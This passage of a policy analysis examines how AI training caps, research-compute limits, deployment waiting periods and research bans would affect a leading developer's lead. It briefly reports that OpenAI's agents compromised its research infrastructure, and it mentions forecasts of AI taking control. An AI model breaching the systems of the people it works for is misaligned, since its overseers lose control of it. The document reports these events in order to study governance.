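The ratio would reach only 12 in the first decade, so its limit of 100 is a poor guide to that period. For larger input advantages, the limit has no practical meaning. By the earlier rough estimate, a developer with ten times the compute would progress six times as fast under full automation. With an η of 0.15, the ratio would then tend towards about 150,000, but other constraints would surely intervene first.

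The time lag behaves differently here than with a steadily accelerating leader. With constant inputs and an advantage of 2, the follower takes twice as long to reach every level of efficiency. After ten years it is five years behind, and the lag keeps growing even when the efficiency ratio between the two has almost levelled off. The lead in months can therefore grow without limit while the lead in efficiency stays bounded, or the reverse.

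A lead shrinks when the leader and follower have equal inputs. If both have the same chips and staff, η is 0.15, and the leader starts three times as efficient as the follower, it will be only about 1.9 times as efficient after five years, even if the follower copies nothing.

Copying and diminishing returns reinforce each other in narrowing a lead. As ideas get harder to find, both developers' own speeds fall, and so does the difference between them. If δ stays the same, the resting gap shrinks towards zero and the ratio towards 1. A large lead in methods therefore needs strong feedback, a steadily growing advantage in inputs or very effective secrecy to be permanent, though it needs much less to last several years.

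### Whether a larger ratio buys more ability

Even a growing efficiency ratio might matter less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that extra compute brings ever smaller improvements, so developers with small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the best. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. The comparison uses a standard formula for loss, or prediction error:

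loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute. The 1.7 is a floor on the loss, so only the first term can improve. The difference in loss between the two developers rises for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in their spending keeps widening.

A training cap removes the difference in spending on training but leaves the difference in methods, and the formula still applies. Suppose the follower has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP and the leader is 4.2 times as efficient. The difference in loss is about 0.028. If both developers then become a hundred times as efficient, the ratio of their efficiencies is unchanged, but the difference in loss halves to 0.014. To keep the original difference, the leader would have to raise the ratio from 4.2 to about 29. No ratio could produce a difference greater than 0.07 at that point, because the follower's loss could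 fall by only that much more.

This argument is strong for predicting a fixed body of text but much weaker for abilities in general. Gundlach and colleagues name the main exceptions, which are models that learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate. Such models are no longer learning a fixed distribution of human text, and these methods are now central to leading models. A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict text that involves it, but only a small fraction of text does. Small advantages also matter in contests, where they may decide who wins.

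Their evidence on actual models was mixed. Among models at a fixed price for use, the best steadily got closer to the overall leaders. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same research group at MIT, explains why different measures give different answers. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes when one's effective compute grows exponentially faster than the other's, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, is meek because both developers approach the top. Among measures with no maximum, the dividing line is growth proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Under mild conditions, any measure that grows at least that fast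 is mighty.

A lead in the same ability can matter more to one user than to another. In one of their examples, two engineers use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Once every good model gets nearly everything right, this engineer hardly cares which one to use. The second wants to hand over the longest task that an agent can finish reliably, and the length of that task has no obvious maximum.

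Fogelson and colleagues also give a way to estimate the second engineer's gain. Under the usual formula for loss, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. If a long task succeeds only when every step does, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete. So with an efficiency ratio of 4.2, the leader's model can handle tasks about 25% longer than the follower's can, and with a ratio of 17.5, about 55% longer. These figures probably understate the advantage, because agents can notice and correct their own mistakes and because trial-and-error training may bring larger gains than the formula for text prediction implies.

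On a logarithmic scale such as the Capabilities Index, the gap stays constant if copying holds the efficiency ratio fixed, and grows if the ratio keeps growing. Secrecy would delay convergence on bounded measures, and Fogelson and colleagues expect eventual convergence only if some progress continues to reach everyone. They also stress that a gap that eventually closes usually widens first, possibly for a long time.

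Followers may catch up on today's tests and still trail the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason, separating two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware. The *access effect* lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could do it. The *performance effect* raises the performance a given budget can achieve, so the improvements that let followers reach the previous best performance also let the leader go beyond it.

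In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, the leader tends to discover each new capability first because it spends more on compute. A cap would remove that advantage in training. But they also consider unequal access to better methods. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Under a cap, who reaches a new capability first would depend on private methods like these.

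If a capability appears at some threshold of effective compute, the leader has exclusive use of it for the length of the time lag. Suppose the threshold is ten times the follower's present effective compute and the efficiency ratio is 3. If both developers improve threefold a year, the leader reaches the threshold after about 13 months and the follower a year later. If both improve ninefold a year, the leader reaches it in under seven months and the follower six months later. Faster progress at the same ratio brings new capabilities sooner and shortens each period of exclusive use.

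The value of such a period depends on the field. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer would gain almost nothing by being first to improve on them now. Chess programs have kept getting stronger, but even a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so the extra strength matters only against other programs. Pilz and colleagues point to financial trading and lawsuits as cases where a slight edge over an opponent can be enough to win most of the reward. Chan and colleagues raise the same possibility for military and cyber operations, where a state might use rapid AI progress to make a modest lead decisive before its rivals could copy it.

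## Rules that would strengthen or weaken the leader's advantage

Governments could combine a training cap with other rules, some of which would affect the leader's advantage more than the cap. These rules could limit how much research the leader does, delay its use of better models to speed up research, or change how quickly followers copy its work.

| Rule | Likely effect on the efficiency ratio | Main cost |
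|---|---|---|
| Same percentage limit on every company's research compute | Shrinks only if copying continues at its old rate | Slower progress for everyone |
| Same absolute limit for every company | Shrinks more | Leaders give up most of their research |
| Waiting period before a new model does research | Small now, larger if research accelerates | Research continues with weaker models |
| Ban on efficiency research | Stops growing and may shrink | Intrusive policing and lost benefits |
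| Sharing of methods or models | Shrinks | Dangerous abilities spread |
| Stronger security and less distillation | Grows | Power concentrates in the leading companies |
| Lower cap as methods improve | Little direct change | Inspectors must watch ever smaller groups of chips |

### Limits on research compute

A training cap leaves a company free to use its other chips for research agents and experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting that work too. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. Their limit would apply to "capabilities" compute, which covers experiments, data generation, the training of more capable models and the agents that help with any of these.

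In their example, a company cuts this work from 66% of its compute to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. The rest goes to safety research and monitoring for misuse.

An equal percentage limit leaves the larger company ahead. Suppose the leader has 100,000 H100s, the follower has 10,000, and both cut the share they use for research from 66% to 20%. The leader's research compute falls from 66,000 H100s to 20,000 and the follower's from 6,600 to 2,000, so the leader still has ten times as much. By the earlier rough estimate for fully automated research, each company's own research would slow to about 39% of its former pace, and the leader would still make discoveries about six times as fast as the follower.

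The lead could still shrink, because slower discovery gives the follower more time to copy. In one case from the previous section, automation doubled the leader's speed and the efficiency ratio settled at 4.2. If both developers' own research slows to 39% of its former pace while the follower still closes a tenth of the gap each month, the ratio settles at about 1.8. But copying also takes experiments, and if the limit slows copying as much as discovery, the ratio stays at 4.2 and the time lag grows from about 8 months to 20.

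An absolute limit on research compute would help followers more. If every company could use at most 5,000 H100s for research, the leader would lose 92% of its research compute and the follower 24%, leaving them with equal amounts. The leader's research would slow to about 13% of its former pace. A leading country would have little reason to accept such a rule unless it feared rapid progress more than it valued its lead.

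A percentage limit also allows more research compute as a company grows. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, a company that cut its research share to 20% would regain its original research compute in about ten months. Using the freed compute to serve more customers could speed up that growth by bringing in revenue for more chips. A small developer would gain less, since it might not have enough customers to sell the freed compute to.

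The proposal would probably slow the whole field only modestly. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect that delay to be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Some economic modelling suggests that governments could get much of the safety benefit without limiting capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking compute for safety work from customers, which doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, with taking it from capabilities research, which delays them. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, using customers' compute for safety research, mostly in the early period, cuts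 the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody can yet check. Such a rule also would not reduce the leader's research advantage.

### What outsiders could check

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all of its computing jobs in GPU-hours, sort them into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. Companies might hide or mislabel work to evade a limit, so an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%.

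Companies may publish some of this anyway. Anthropic has released its first measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. It expects these numbers to change if companies agree to slow down, so outsiders could watch for that change.

To judge a lead, however, auditors would need to know a company's total compute as well as the share used for research. A company whose total more than tripled could cut research from 66% to 20% and still spend as much compute on it as before. Even with both figures, auditors would know only how much compute went into the search for better methods, not how much the search had improved efficiency.

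Capabilities research is also hard to define. Better debugging tools, for example, help both safety and capabilities researchers. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, so they would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This closes a large loophole but would discourage some useful safety research. Leicht (2026) argues more broadly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people easily agree to "pace" AI, but that nobody knows what the word means in practice and many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed.

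### When only one country limits research

A limit in the United States alone would restrain the present leaders and leave Chinese followers free. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America could afford this because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. (The rough estimate for fully automated research would give 2.7.)

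By those figures, a cut as deep as Dean and Larsen's would leave the two companies with almost the same research compute, if both started with 66% of their compute in research and only the American one dropped to 20%. The American lead would then shrink, because the Chinese company could also copy. At a diffusion rate of 10% a month, half of the gap would disappear in about seven months. America could keep its lead under such a limit only by making copying much harder, and Parrack wants companies to use the slower period to protect themselves against espionage.

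Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its compute in one project. If four American companies shared their country's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. Each would do research only 1.5 times as fast if research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures roughly imply.

However, slowing the leader also slows a follower that depends on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. In the earlier model of copying, the follower got more than half of its progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up but then advance only at the speed of its own research.

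In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn against rules that put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. They also give weight to the possible harms of slower AI progress, such as delayed medical treatments. Instead, they propose a conditional rule, under which governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and companies would move compute out of that work only once it crossed a threshold. This avoids slowing progress too early, but it depends on officials recognising in time that the threshold has been crossed, perhaps when research is moving faster than ever.

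### Waiting periods

Another approach is to restrict which models can do research, rather than how much research is done. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for AI legislation. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could extend it.

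Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of the pressure that investors and competitors put on AI companies. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

During the 60-day wait, researchers keep using the previous model. If the rule delayed only one better model, it would just postpone that model's benefits by 60 days. Repeated delays also slow the feedback, because each model starts helping to build the next one later than it otherwise would.

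The research growth model gives an idea of how large this effect is. Suppose agents do all of the research and efficiency doubles every D days. Agents that are w days out of date do less work on the same chips than the newest ones would, by a factor of 2^(w/D). With the earlier weight of 0.55 on labour,

D = D₀ × 2^(0.55 × w/D)

where D₀ is the doubling time without a wait. The table gives D in days.

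| Doubling time without a wait (days) | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 (threefold growth a year) | 235 | 252 | 262 |
| 115 (ninefold growth a year) | 120 | 136 | 146 |
| 30 | 35 | 48 | 56 |
| 10 | 14 | 25 | 31 |

If efficiency would otherwise grow ninefold a year, a 60-day wait reduces the pace by only about 15%. If it would otherwise double every ten days, the same wait reduces the pace by 60%. The rule therefore slows very fast progress the most, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod". But it sets no firm maximum speed, because the older models keep improving too.

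More detailed forecasts also show modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model of rapid AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The results agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

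Critics who want development to stop consider these delays far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extreme capabilities. Six full waits would total 84 days, but the true delay would probably be shorter because work continues during each wait.

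Delaying training can achieve even less. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve its safeguards, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in that time. But Lifland's model suggests that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Researchers kept finding better methods during the delay, and the postponed run could use them.

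annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, designs a waiting period around this problem. The developer could continue training during the wait, because stopping would let improvements build up and then arrive together in a larger jump. It would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

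### Who gains from a waiting period

A waiting period that applied to everyone would slow the fastest developer most. In the table, a 60-day wait slows a developer that doubles its efficiency every 115 days by about 15%, but slows one that doubles it every 230 days by only 9%. A rule that covered only frontier models would favour followers more, since it might not cover theirs. But a delay of a few weeks would do little to reduce a lead of several months.

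Much longer waits could remove the leader's advantage in research agents. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If every country adopted this rule and leaders released their models within nine months of finishing training, leaders and followers could do research with the same agents. Leaders would still have their private methods and more chips.

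If the United States alone adopted the rule, American researchers could end up with worse agents than their Chinese competitors. Given the lags evaluators have found, a Chinese company could use a model equivalent to an American one from six months ago, while an American company would have to use one from nine months ago.

A delay can cover both customers and the developer's own staff, or staff alone. If it covered staff alone, a rival could rent the new model and use it for research before its maker could. This would matter only if companies released models within days of finishing them, but Anthropic used its recent models internally for some time before releasing them.

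elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge limits on research compute to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a compute limit slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run. The comparison comes from the group that proposed the compute limit, and it acknowledges that the choice is close.

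### How OpenAI moved its research compute

Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest how researchers respond when a rule restricts only one kind of model. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused trial-and-error training on its latest models for two weeks. Then, on 7 August, it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on Astra to more secure computer systems.

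The following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the combined allocation, which fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI interprets this as researchers switching to other models, and staff reports support this. But the figures cover only one week of the trial-and-error training work in the analysis. They also measure the chips used rather than the research results, and research with weaker models may have been much less productive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new security requirements as costly and says they delayed frontier research. Monitoring alone took extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covered.

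The episode is still good evidence that a narrow limit shifts compute to other research instead of freeing it for other purposes. Under a waiting period, the chips would stay in research with older models, as Gould and Bostock assume. A limit on total research compute would move chips out of research, provided that it counted work on every model.

A training cap limits only large training runs, so companies would move some compute from those runs into efficiency research. The immediate effect might be small. If final training runs use 10% of research and development compute, as one estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, moving all of that compute to experiments would increase experiment compute by about 11%. The effect would grow if companies had planned much larger runs for later years.

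### Bans on efficiency research

Besides limiting compute, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research into AI algorithms (Article VIII). That restriction would remove the first premise of the argument for a growing lead.

A successful ban would stop the leader from getting further ahead, but it might also protect the existing lead. Suppose the ratio is 4.2 when the ban starts and followers are still allowed to learn existing methods. At a diffusion rate of 10% a month, the ratio would fall to about 1.5 after a year and 1.1 after two. If the ban also covered experiments to reproduce the leader's methods, the ratio would stay close to 4.2. Whether followers caught up would therefore depend on the ban's wording, and with any exemption for copying, inspectors would have to distinguish copying from new research, which is hard.

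The main practical objection is that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors can count chips, but a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took negligible computation to develop. Scher and colleagues would therefore rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, along with other checks. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so colleagues might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project.

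Barnett argues that this approach is weak because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and because governments might refuse inspectors access to classified projects even if those projects complied. Automated research would make enforcement harder, since a state could use AI agents instead of the researchers whom inspectors were tracking. A ban is easiest to enforce before AI can do the research, but its supporters also have the weakest evidence at that stage that it is needed.

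Another objection is that a ban would restrict freedom of research. Officials would have to decide which mathematical ideas people may investigate or publish, and a government could use that power against its critics. A ban could also hold back the benefits of better algorithms, such as cheaper medical models and university research on modest hardware. The drafters answer that they would target only research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines inspections. This narrows the ban, but a general improvement in training could still count as either permitted or forbidden.

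Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. It would forgo some beneficial AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They think the danger of human extinction justifies them. Barnett gives a more practical reason to consider restricting research, which is that governments probably could not restrain AI progress for more than a few months without some such restrictions. Readers who think that extinction is unlikely, or that progress under a cap would be slow, have much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

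### Sharing methods and models

Sharing rules would weaken the leader's advantage by helping followers copy its discoveries faster. In the case with a ratio of 4.2, doubling the diffusion rate from 10% to 20% a month would reduce the ratio to about 2 and cut the time lag from eight months to four. The leader could keep making discoveries as quickly as before, but it would have exclusive use of them for less time.

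The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the international proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, favours a limited form of transparency. In Lifland and colleagues' version, companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to transparent safety research. They would publish all code and outputs from that research, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5% of compute for private capabilities research.

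The main purpose of requiring companies to publish their safety research is to discourage them from disguising capabilities research as safety work, since rivals would see the results. If the requirement succeeded, the published material would contain few valuable training methods, so it would help followers little. The rule would affect the leader's advantage mostly by leaving only a small amount of compute for private research.

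Requiring leaders to publish their training methods would narrow the gap more directly, but it would also help people outside the agreement, because every published improvement reduces the computation a hostile group needs to train a dangerous model. In Barnett's extreme case, one consumer GPU is enough, and inspectors could not monitor every such chip. Companies would also have less reason to pay for discoveries they had to give away. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that leaders would strongly resist such a rule.

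Governments could instead give followers access to the leaders' models while keeping the weights and methods secret. This would remove the leader's advantage from private agents, which was about 1.7-fold in the earlier example. But followers could then distil the models, and a model with Astra's hacking abilities would be dangerous if many people had access to it.

Some security measures would instead widen the leader's advantage. Fist and colleagues want the American government to help companies prevent distillation and protect their weights from theft. If such measures halved the diffusion rate, the ratio in the same case would rise from 4.2 to 17.5. They also warn that a widening gap between companies' internal models and public ones could give a few companies great economic power. Security against theft and a balance of power between developers are both reasonable aims, but a government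 may have to give up some of one to get the other.

### Lowering the cap as methods improve

Barnett argues that officials would have to lower the cap whenever developers could train dangerous models below it. Because both developers face the same cap, lowering it doesn't change the ratio of their efficiencies. Lowering the cap can hold absolute abilities steady, but not for both developers at once if their methods improve at different rates.

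In the table, as in the earlier example, the leader starts three times as efficient as the follower, and its efficiency grows sixfold a year while the follower's grows threefold. Officials lower the cap just enough to keep the leader's effective compute constant.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Leader's effective compute | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
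| Follower's effective compute | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Efficiency ratio | 3 | 6 | 12 |

If officials lowered the cap to match the leader's progress, the leader's effective compute would stay constant and the follower's would fall. After a year, the best new model the follower could legally train would have half the effective compute of its old one. If officials matched the cap to the follower's progress instead, the follower's effective compute would stay constant and the leader's would double every year. To choose between these policies, officials would need to know how efficient the leader's private methods are.

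A lower cap can still affect the lead indirectly. It helps followers by reducing the compute needed for full-size experiments. But under the text-prediction formula used earlier, the same efficiency ratio produces a larger difference in loss when compute is lower. Cutting both developers' effective compute tenfold would widen the difference in loss between their models by about 43%.

The cap might also have to fall very quickly. At Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold efficiency gains a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP within two years to hold AI abilities constant. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at 40% of full speed, such a group would need more than five years to reach the higher cap but only five days to reach the lower one. At the lower cap, inspectors would have to watch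 much smaller groups of chips, which would cost far more and be more intrusive.

Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running models that predate the agreement, and the leader's old model might remain the best research agent for years. A follower could not legally train an equally good model until its methods improved enough to make up for the smaller amount of training compute allowed. Unless the agreement also restricted the use of these older models in research or gave followers access to them, a strict cap could protect the leader's advantage in research labour from the day it took effect.
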